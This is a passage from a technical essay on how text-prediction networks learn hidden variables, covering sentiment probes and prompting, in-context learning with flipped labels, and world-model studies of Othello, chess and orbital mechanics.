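Predicting the text from the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. The middle row matters more for learning from text alone. There, the network learned to predict the comment without knowing its label, as in ordinary next-token training, and then predicted the label. It relied on shortcuts just as much as before. Predicting text therefore doesn't by itself stop a classifier from using shortcuts, at least when the text is the same labelled collection. The experiment didn't test the effect of adding a much larger unlabelled collection.

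Predicting text from labels doesn't always work better either. Li and colleagues built an artificial dataset with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and over a thousand noise features. A simple classifier that models the features of each class gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both common and uncommon cases.

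Some shortcuts, called annotation artefacts, come from the labelling itself. For example, the slider that judges used to rate phrases for the Treebank started at neutral, so a judge who found a phrase tiring might have left it there. If that happened mostly with long phrases, a network could learn that long phrases are neutral. This is only a possibility, but a label left at neutral out of habit looks the same in the training data as one chosen as a judgement about sentiment.

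Text prediction uses no annotators, but the model still learns the correlations in its corpus. Suppose "battery" is twice as common in complaints as in praise. A text predictor should then treat the word as evidence of a complaint, with base-2 log-odds of −1, because that improves its predictions. If "good" counts +2, the probability that "The battery is good" comes from a favourable review is 0.67, compared with 0.8 for "good" alone. The lower probability may be right for predicting the rest of the review, but it is a poor judgement of the sentence. The same arithmetic applies to a nationality or a dialect that appears more often in hostile text.

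More text from the same source would only strengthen the correlation the network has learned. With labels, developers can choose examples that balance it out. But Li and colleagues point out that developers often have to know which correlation to look for.

### Comparisons on matched data

The 2017 network and a supervised classifier usually differ in size, architecture and training text as well as objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained the same type of network, an LSTM, on text from the same source for four tasks: predicting words, translating English into German, predicting a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought), and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). They then trained small classifiers on the networks' internal numbers to identify each word's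 part of speech and its more detailed grammatical role.

Word prediction gave the best results. A pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, did better after training on a million sentences than a translation model trained on five million or a skip-thought model trained on 63 million. The autoencoder could reproduce its input almost perfectly, but it was the only model that didn't consistently improve with more text, which suggests that copying a sentence doesn't require much grammar.

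The comparison has some limits. An untrained network was only 3 points behind the best language models on parts of speech and 8 points behind on grammatical roles. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the classifiers having enough labelled data to memorise combinations of neighbouring words. With 1% of that data, the untrained network fell below all the trained ones. A language model that read only forwards was also 8 points behind on grammatical roles, so the best models gained much of their advantage from seeing the words on both sides. The study tested grammar rather than sentiment, and none of its four training tasks used class labels.

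Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared text prediction with label training. They trained transformers from scratch on nine labelled text collections, including Treebank sentences and IMDB reviews. Some networks learned only to predict the label. Others learned to predict the text given the label, to predict the text and then the label, to fill in hidden words, or to restore text that the researchers had gradually masked (diffusion). They used three sizes of network and trained on anywhere from 128 examples to the full collection, for a total of 2,835 training runs.

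The best method depended on network size and the number of examples. In one-layer networks, only label training improved much with more data. In 12-layer networks with few examples, diffusion and predicting the text from the label both did better than label training, but their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. With plenty of examples, filling in hidden words worked best in these larger networks. Kasa and colleagues suggest that this method works like pretraining and label training at once.

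Label training had other advantages. On five-class Treebank sentences, the label-trained networks gave reliable probabilities at every sample size. For more than 80% of sentences, the probabilities rose to a single peak and then fell across the ordered classes, as they should, compared with 13% for random orderings of five numbers. The networks had therefore kept the order of the classes, which full neural collapse would have erased. Researchers also had to delete 51% of the words or word fragments to lower the 12-layer label-trained networks' score by 10%, compared with 38% for networks that predicted text from labels.

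A network that scores every word can be worse at handling random deletions even if it is better at handling misleading correlations, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that such networks avoid shortcuts.

These experiments gave all the methods the same labelled texts, so they didn't test the main practical advantage of text prediction, which is that it can also learn from unlabelled text. They also measured only classification. A fuller comparison would train identical networks on the same reviews, some to predict the text and some to predict the star rating, and then test what each had learned about sentiment, topic and writing style.

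### When labels work better

Training on labels tends to work better when there are plenty of them, as with the Yelp reviews. On MPQA, the dataset of opinion phrases from the news, the best supervised system in Radford and colleagues' comparison scored 93.3%, almost five points more than their network.

Labels are also better when the exact boundary of a category matters. A shop that wants to forward only serious complaints to its staff has to decide what counts as serious, and its decision may depend on its refund policy, which a model can't learn by predicting reviews.

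Labels probably help most with properties that hardly affect the rest of the text. Suppose a long, cheerful review of a child's car seat mentions once that a strap had frayed near the buckle. The remark may barely affect later words, so a text predictor gains little by remembering it. But a label for whether a review reports a safety fault can provide up to 1 bit of information, however brief the report was.

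The review must contain some sign of the labelled property. If nothing in the wording distinguishes paid reviews from sincere ones, for example, a network can't learn the difference from labels. It can only memorise its training examples or learn a shortcut.

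## How a few labels or a prompt recover what prediction has learned

A network trained to predict reviews may compute a number that is high after praise and low after complaints, but nothing links that number to the word "positive". To turn the network into a sentiment classifier, someone has to find the number, decide which end counts as positive, and choose a cut-off. This can take far fewer labels than learning sentiment from scratch, because the network already learned to compute the number from text when it was trained to predict.

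### Why a few labels can be enough

Suppose one of a network's 4,096 units is always above zero after favourable reviews and below zero after unfavourable ones, or the reverse, and the signs of the other units are random. After *n* labelled reviews, a random unit has a 2/2ⁿ chance of having matched every label or the opposite of every label. The expected number of random units that fit as well as the right one is about four with 11 labels and below 0.01 with 20. A network with twice as many units would need only one more label to keep that number the same.

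Real units are less tidy, but this is probably why Radford and colleagues' probe needed only 11 labels to match one supervised system and 232 to match a stronger one. A classifier that starts from raw text also has to learn that "superb" resembles "great" and that "not" can reverse both, and it can't learn that from 11 sentences.

A few labels may not be enough if sentiment lies along a direction across many units. A probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can usually fit any labels on 4,096 reviews, even random ones, so training also needs a penalty to select among the directions that fit. An L1 penalty favours directions that use few units, while an L2 penalty favours directions along which the reviews differ a lot. A handful of labels works well only if the penalty favours the sentiment direction.

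Wang divides a linear probe's excess error into a part inherited from pretraining and a part due to the limited number of labels. More labels reduce only the second part. The 2017 network's accuracy on Yelp reviews levelled off after about ten labels, which fits this division if most of the remaining error came from pretraining.

The labels also have to show which variable the developer wants. A dozen labelled reviews of kettles could fit either emotional tone or verdict, and a thousand more might not distinguish them. One labelled review in which the two differ, like the disgusted but favourable one of the horror novel, would show which of them the developer means.

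### Sentiment as sentence completion

A language model can also classify a review through its next-word probabilities, as Saunshi, Malladi and Arora explain in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. After a favourable film review, a good predictor should give ":)" a higher probability than ":(". But both probabilities will be tiny, because a word that starts a new sentence, such as "The", is much more likely. If we add "This movie is" to the end of the review, adjectives such as "good" and "boring" become likely, and their probabilities reveal the sentiment.

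To turn this into a classifier, we give each word *w* a weight *v*(*w*) and add up the weighted probabilities:

score = sum over words of *v*(*w*) × P(*w* | review and prompt)

A positive score means "favourable". We can use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* × score), where *y* is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The loss is zero if the score has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Every misclassified review has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the error rate.

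Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a score, computed from the true probabilities, solves it. Formally, a task is (τ, *B*)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than *B* in absolute value, gives an average loss of at most τ.

For example, suppose that after a favourable review and "This movie is", people write "good" with probability 0.08 and "boring" with probability 0.02, and that these probabilities are reversed after an unfavourable review. We give "good" a weight of *B*, "boring" a weight of −*B*, and all other words a weight of zero. The score is 0.06*B* for a favourable review and −0.06*B* for an unfavourable one. With *B* = 16.7, the scores are 1 and −1, so the loss is zero and the task is (0, 16.7)-natural. If both words were a hundred times less likely, as they might be without the prompt, *B* would have to be 1,667.

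A real model has only estimates of these probabilities. Let ε be its excess cross-entropy, the average divergence between the true probabilities and its own, measured here with natural logarithms (one unit is 1.44 bits). The theorem states that a linear classifier on the model's probabilities can achieve

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2*B*²ε/γ)

The number γ, at most 1, measures how well the training text covers the task. If the task's texts make up a representative thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001.

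The proof takes the weights that work for the true probabilities and applies them to the model's. It has three steps:

1. The hinge loss changes by no more than the score does, and the average change in the score is at most the square root of the average squared change.
2. The average squared change over the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average over all the training text.
3. For any one text, the squared change is at most 2*B*² times the divergence. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two sets of probabilities can be if their divergence is small.

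In the example, suppose that after a favourable review the model assigns a probability of 0.07 to "good", 0.03 to "boring", and the correct probability to every other word. The score falls from 1 to 0.67, which is still positive, so the classification is correct. The divergence is 0.0026. By the third step, a divergence of that size could change the score by as much as 1.20, but here the score changed by 0.33.

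Because of the square root, cutting the excess loss to a quarter only halves the second term. With *B* = 16.7, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.24, so the classifier makes errors on at most 24% of reviews. With γ = 0.001, the bound is 7.5, which guarantees nothing. To bring it back to 0.24, the model would have to be within 0.0000001 of the best possible loss. The bound is weak because it allows for all of the model's excess loss to fall on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly, and they prove a stronger version that accounts for this.

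A prompt can also make the bound worse. The prompt "This movie is" lowers *B*, but it also lowers γ if people rarely write those words after a finished review.

### How well the theorem fits a real model

Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on a small GPT-2 model. They trained linear classifiers on about 6,900 labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using different outputs of the model, with and without a prompt:

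| What the classifier receives | Accuracy without a prompt | Accuracy with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of at most four words | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Probabilities of about 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Average embedding of the predicted next word | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| All 768 numbers in the last layer | 87.5% | 89.4% |

A few words are enough to recover much of the sentiment, as the theory would predict. But the last layer's numbers, which researchers normally use for probes, work better than the features the theorems cover. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee for the average embedding of the next word. Under a further assumption, this average is a linear function of the last layer's numbers, but on Treebank sentences the best linear fit missed 28 percent of the average embedding's squared length. Saunshi and colleagues do not explain why the last layer works better.

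The theorem also assumes the model already predicts well. It would apply equally to a table of word counts with the same excess loss, so it doesn't explain how gradient descent gets a network near the optimum, or why the network comes to represent sentiment during training. Saunshi and colleagues set aside the effects of architecture and training, which they considered too hard to analyse with existing theory.

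The guarantee also does not cover every property people might want to label. A classifier would need enormous weights to detect a safety fault like the frayed car-seat strap from the next-word probabilities, so *B* would be large and the guarantee useless.

### The "very" test in the first GPT model

OpenAI had already tried sentence completion in 2018 with its first GPT model, a transformer trained to predict the text of a few thousand books. The team added the word "very" to the end of each Treebank sentence and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. This method classified about 80% of the sentences correctly. The researchers chose the words but used no labelled sentences to train the model or a probe.

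They also ran similar tests on other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, at successive stages of pretraining. Scores rose steadily as the model got better at predicting text, while networks with random weights did no better than chance. The ability therefore came from training, though the tests don't show what the model learned at each stage.

The 80% figure may depend on details of the test. *Language Model Demos*, an outside adaptation of OpenAI's code on notebook.community, reports only 73% for the same method. One possible weakness is the cut-off between positive and negative. Suppose the model gives "positive" three times the probability of "negative" after a neutral sentence, because "very positive" is a more common phrase than "very negative". The right cut-off is then a ratio of 3, and a cut-off of 1 would misclassify many mild complaints. A few labelled sentences could correct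 the cut-off without changing the model.

When OpenAI trained the whole model further on labelled sentences, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The model had evidently learned much of what the task needed from prediction, but the further training still removed more than half of the errors.

### Tasks written as text

OpenAI trained the next model, GPT-2, on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) says the model was trained "simply to predict the next word". In the accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that such a model could learn to perform tasks because people demonstrate them in ordinary writing.

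Suppose some web pages print a review followed by "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative". Label training would count the loss only on the last word. Next-token training counts it on every word, including the last. If *r* is the share of all tokens that are answers of this kind, the average loss is

(1 − *r*) × loss on other tokens + *r* × loss on answers

A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere minimises both parts, so the best possible text predictor is also the best possible sentiment classifier for those pages. Nobody has to mark which words are the answers.

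This is correct for a model at the optimum, but real models don't reach it. If one token in a million is a sentiment answer, a model that guesses every answer at 50% raises its average loss by at most a millionth of a bit. It could predict text almost perfectly and still be useless at the task. This is the same problem as a small γ in the theorem. A network too small to predict everything well may also achieve a lower loss by using its capacity for more common text.

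Radford, Wu and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, calling the setting a "toy" one. In their preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Even the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, underfitted its training text.

The researchers tested GPT-2 on translation between English and French, even though its training text contained little French. They had tried to remove non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000. Some of it came with translations, as in an article quoting a man who prefers the word "parfum" to "perfume". They gave GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

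GPT-2 scored 5 for translation into French, slightly worse than word-by-word replacement with an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 for translation into English, where its knowledge of English helped, but the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 had learned something about translation from very few demonstrations, but it was far from the optimum in the argument.

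Sentiment should be easier than translation into French, which requires the model to learn a language from those 10 megabytes. The model can complete "Sentiment:" by connecting just two words to a sentiment variable it has already learned from millions of other sentences. So rare demonstrations may be enough for a task when the model has already learned most of what the task requires from common text.

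### Examples in the prompt

Developers can also put labelled examples in the prompt, followed by the text they want the model to classify. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it learns from the examples exists only in its activations while it processes that prompt.

In *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025), models given no examples already separated positive from negative financial texts well but usually misclassified neutral ones. A few examples improved classification of neutral texts without making it worse for the other two classes, and adding more made little difference. The models seem to have learned from the examples where to put the class boundaries, rather than what sentiment is.

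Flipping the labels is a stricter test of what models take from examples. If every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", a model can follow the examples or the usual meaning of the labels, but not both. Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), with 16 examples per class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%.

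The results below are averages over several two-class tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and financial news. PaLM is a Google model that was only pretrained, and Flan-PaLM is the same model after further training on instructions.

| Model | Accuracy with all labels flipped |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, all four sizes | About 50% or higher |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 22.5% |
| PaLM, best result at following the flips | 31% |
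| Flan-PaLM, all three sizes | About 50% or higher |

With correct labels, text-davinci-002 scored 90.3%, so reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%. With flipped labels, it reversed most of its answers, while small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pretraining, and that training on instructions makes them less likely to do so. But text-davinci-002 had been through post-training, so post-training doesn't always prevent such overriding.

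They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which normally have nothing to do with sentiment. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones on average, but on film reviews even small models could do better than guessing. This fits the idea that the models already had a sentiment variable and needed the examples only to attach new names to it.

A model can also follow flipped labels using the concept it already has. To answer "negative" after every favourable review, it still has to recognise which reviews are favourable. A model that couldn't detect sentiment would score about 50% on a sentiment task, so a score far below 50% is evidence that a model can detect sentiment.

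### Later results with flipped labels

Later experiments suggest that reversing familiar labels is harder for models than learning new ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones. They predicted flipped labels better than chance, but with less certainty than normal labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial sentiment than to adopt a persona.

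Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled examples, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of Treebank sentences correctly. With flipped labels, it scored 47.4%, so it neither followed the examples consistently nor ignored them.

Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible with two labels, so it would be zero for any model. The fall to 47.4% is better evidence, but it came from only eight examples, a quarter as many as Wei and colleagues used.

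*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, found that all the models it tested could learn tasks with flipped labels from examples, including two small ones with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The studies used different tasks and numbers of examples, so they don't establish a minimum size. We also can't infer much about the largest models of 2026 from Krishna Kumar's models or these two small ones.

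Further training can also change how a model treats labels. Symbol tuning trains a model on prompts whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn their meaning from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that this made instruction-trained models of every size much better at following flipped labels, even though the training included no flipped labels.

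Examples can also mislead a model. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six pretrained models with prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. In the three models tested on sentiment, accuracy on items with the opposite label fell below 15%, at least 84 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. Liu also used nonsense words as labels in a task about cats and dogs. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog".

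The correct answer may still have been present inside the network. When Liu applied the output layer of a small Llama model to its middle layers, "dog" scored higher than "cat" in nearly every case, even when all the examples had the label "cat". In the later layers, "cat" scored higher every time. This could mean that the prompt changed how the model used its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, but the test counted only items whose answer was "dog", so middle layers that always favoured "dog" would have produced the same result. A test that included items with each answer, and used sentiment instead of animals, would be more convincing.

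### Labels inside the training text

The word "positive" is useful in a prompt only if the model has learned how people use it. It may have learned this from ordinary sentences such as "The reviews were very positive", but web text can also contain explicit labels. A shop's page may show five stars beside a glowing review, and a programming tutorial may include rows from a labelled sentiment dataset. The training program treats these stars and labels as ordinary tokens.

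If the rating follows the review in the training text, the loss on the rating is the same as in training on labels. A model that sees the rating first instead learns to predict the review from the rating, as Lipton and colleagues' beer-review network did.

Besides the translations, Radford, Wu and colleagues report in the GPT-2 paper that 1 to 6% of the eight-word sequences in common language-modelling test sets also occurred in the model's training text. In a reading test, about 15% of the news documents were in the training text, and the model scored about 3 points higher on those, on a 100-point scale. The training text did not contain the questions and answers, because the test was newer than the web pages. The overlap therefore helped only a little. The researchers did not measure how often sentiment labels occurred in the training text.

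A present-day model's training data probably includes many reviews with their ratings, so "trained without labels" describes its objective better than its data. Nobody marks the ratings as answers or gives them a separate loss. The early experiments are cleaner tests of learning without labels. Radford and colleagues trained the 2017 network on the text of reviews without the ratings, though some reviewers probably wrote "five stars" in the text. The first GPT model learned from books, where labelled reviews must be rare.

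Researchers could measure how much such labels contribute by training one model on a full web corpus and another on the same corpus with ratings and labelled datasets removed. If a probe found sentiment equally well in both models, but the "very" test worked better in the model trained with the labels, that would mean the labels had mainly taught the model what to call a variable it would have learned anyway.

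## Other hidden variables learned from sequences, and cases where prediction misses them

Web text may contain sentiment labels, so it is hard to tell what a network could have learned without them. Records of board games avoid this problem. A list of moves does not show the board or describe the players, yet both affect which move comes next. Researchers can also replay the moves to find the true board position, whereas they can only estimate a reviewer's true opinion.

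### The board behind a list of Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times because of moves elsewhere on the board, so the legal moves depend on much more than the last few tokens.

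In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token (the other four hold discs from the start). The tokens' embeddings were random before training, so the network started with no information about which squares were neighbours. It had eight layers. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the same network, gives its size as about 25 million weights. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games between human players.

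The network trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

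They then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal numbers. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a nonlinear layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. For the version trained on human games, the nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4%.

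To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the internal numbers by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The training games contained no such boards, so the network could not have memorised which moves go with them.

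### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of their labels, "black" and "white". They replaced these with "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's.

| Method | Best accuracy per square |
|---|---|
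| Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either set of labels into the other. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. As with the review that was favourable only when two units matched, a linear probe can't read the disc's colour from this combination, even if the network stores the disc's owner and the turn along separate directions. Storing "mine" and "yours" probably makes the task easier, because the rules for a legal move are then the same for both players.

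Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. When they changed a disc's colour this way, the network made 0.10 errors per position, about as few as when they edited with gradient descent.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

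The linear result is also a warning for research on sentiment. If a probe for "positive" and "negative" fails, the network may still represent opinion in categories that the researchers haven't tried.

### Player strength in chess

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, whereas sentiment has to be inferred from uncertain evidence. A chess player's strength is more like sentiment, because it does not appear in the list of moves, each move is only weak evidence of it, and it affects all of the player's later moves.

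Suppose weak players leave their queen undefended on 4% of moves and strong players on 0.5%, and the two kinds of player are equally common. After one such blunder, the odds are eight to one that the player is weak, and the probability that their next move is another blunder rises from 2.25% to about 3.6%. A network that predicts moves in human games can therefore reduce its loss by estimating the player's strength.

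Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a network does so. He trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million games people played online, written in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger network had 16 layers and 50 million weights, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

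A linear probe identified which piece, if any, was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen also tested whether the network represented how strong the players were, using their Elo ratings, which were not in the training text. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. This test was easy because it excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050. In a test of estimating exact ratings, where most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, the probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network.

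Karvonen then changed both variables inside the network. For the board, he erased a piece from the network's internal representation when the network was about to move it, without changing the list of moves. Afterwards, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before the edit. Erasing one pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

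To find a direction for player strength, he averaged the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted one average from the other, as researchers do to find a sentiment direction. He also got a strength direction from the probe. The table shows how often the larger network beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish when he added or subtracted a strength direction.

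| Starting position | No change | Strength added | Strength subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen's explanation for the second row is that random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more of it. Adding strength counteracts the network's low estimate of the players' skill, and the network then makes better moves that it was already capable of making. Adding strength helped less in normal games, perhaps because the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network.

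A probe for strength could have detected something that merely correlates with it, such as a preference for certain openings. But adding a marker for openings would be unlikely to raise the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the direction probably carries information about the quality of play. Besides sentiment, then, networks trained only to predict sequences can infer other unwritten properties of the people who produced them.

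### Piecemeal rules in the Othello network

Othello-GPT can't keep track of the board the way a programmer would, by updating it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to carry out the updates one after another. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network has to work out the current board in some other way.

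OthelloGPT seems to track the board partly through a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the network to represent B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not depend on who held D4 before the move, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs a separate rule for the same pattern one row away.

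Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one layer, these trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the positions with the pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues concluded that the network must have other mechanisms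 too.

The network may sometimes predict legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, its predictions of legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network combines the full board with a simpler rule.

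Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on small samples of these labels, and repeated this with many random labellings. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards.

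On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board. Four other designs, which all carry a state from move to move, improved on the first property but got worse on the second.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. In a random game, all legal moves are equally likely, so two boards with the same legal moves have the same next-token probabilities, and distinguishing them doesn't reduce the loss at that step. The boards may allow different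 moves later, but a transformer can reread the move list then. This doesn't explain why the other designs, which can't reread the list, also grouped boards by their legal moves.

These results are compatible with the probes' high accuracy. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.6% per square would still leave at least one wrong square on about 23% of boards (1 − 0.996⁶⁴). A network can also represent a board well enough to choose legal moves without using that representation to learn an unrelated task from a few examples.

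### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen.

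Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

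The test may have been unfair in one respect, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. A planet twice as heavy is pulled twice as hard but is also twice as hard to move. The positions therefore reveal little about a planet's mass, and representing it would hardly help a network predict them. This might explain errors in the size of the force, but it does not explain why the formulas got the distance wrong.

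The network could predict orbits without gravity because there is another way to do it. Long before Newton, Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. If the sun is at the origin, every point on such an ellipse satisfies

*r* = *p* + *ax* + *by*

where *x* and *y* are the planet's coordinates, and *p*, *a* and *b* are fixed for each orbit. Three earlier positions are enough to find all three numbers. A network could then continue the curve, and judge the planet's speed from the spacing of its earlier positions, without ever computing a force.

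Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first examined Vafa and colleagues' network and found that it had only a rough map of space. Every bin started with a random embedding, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. After training, the best linear readout of the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances, let alone forces that depend on them.

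Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on exact coordinates instead of bins. They added noise to the earlier positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own errors. They also varied how many positions the networks could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because the difference between them gives the velocity. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse.

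| Positions available to the network | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short context represented force almost exactly, and the one with a long context represented the ellipse. The longer context also gave better predictions, so Kepler's method had a lower loss than Newton's. Lowering the loss further would therefore probably not have been enough alone to lead the network to Newton's law.

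Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation than Vafa and colleagues did. The sun's pull was the same in every system and the planet's mass had no effect, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also used probes to read the networks' internal numbers but didn't change those numbers, so we don't know whether the short-context network used the force to compute its predictions.

The same could happen with sentiment, for example if a network tracked the emotional tone of reviews instead of the writers' verdicts. We would notice only in cases where tone and verdict differed, much as Vafa and colleagues noticed the problem when they asked for forces instead of positions.

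### Hidden variables several steps above the words

A concept can also be useful for prediction but take too much text to learn. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) calculates how much text it takes to learn such concepts in an artificial language.

Sentences in this language come from a tree with *L* layers of hidden symbols above the visible tokens. The program picks a symbol at the top and replaces it with a short sequence of symbols from the layer below, then does the same for each of those until it reaches the tokens. Each layer has *v* symbols, and each hidden symbol has *m* equally likely replacements. For example, the hidden symbol "a" can become either 0 0 0 or 1 0 1. The learner sees only the tokens and has to discover that 0 0 0 and 1 0 1 are synonyms, meaning they come from the same hidden symbol.

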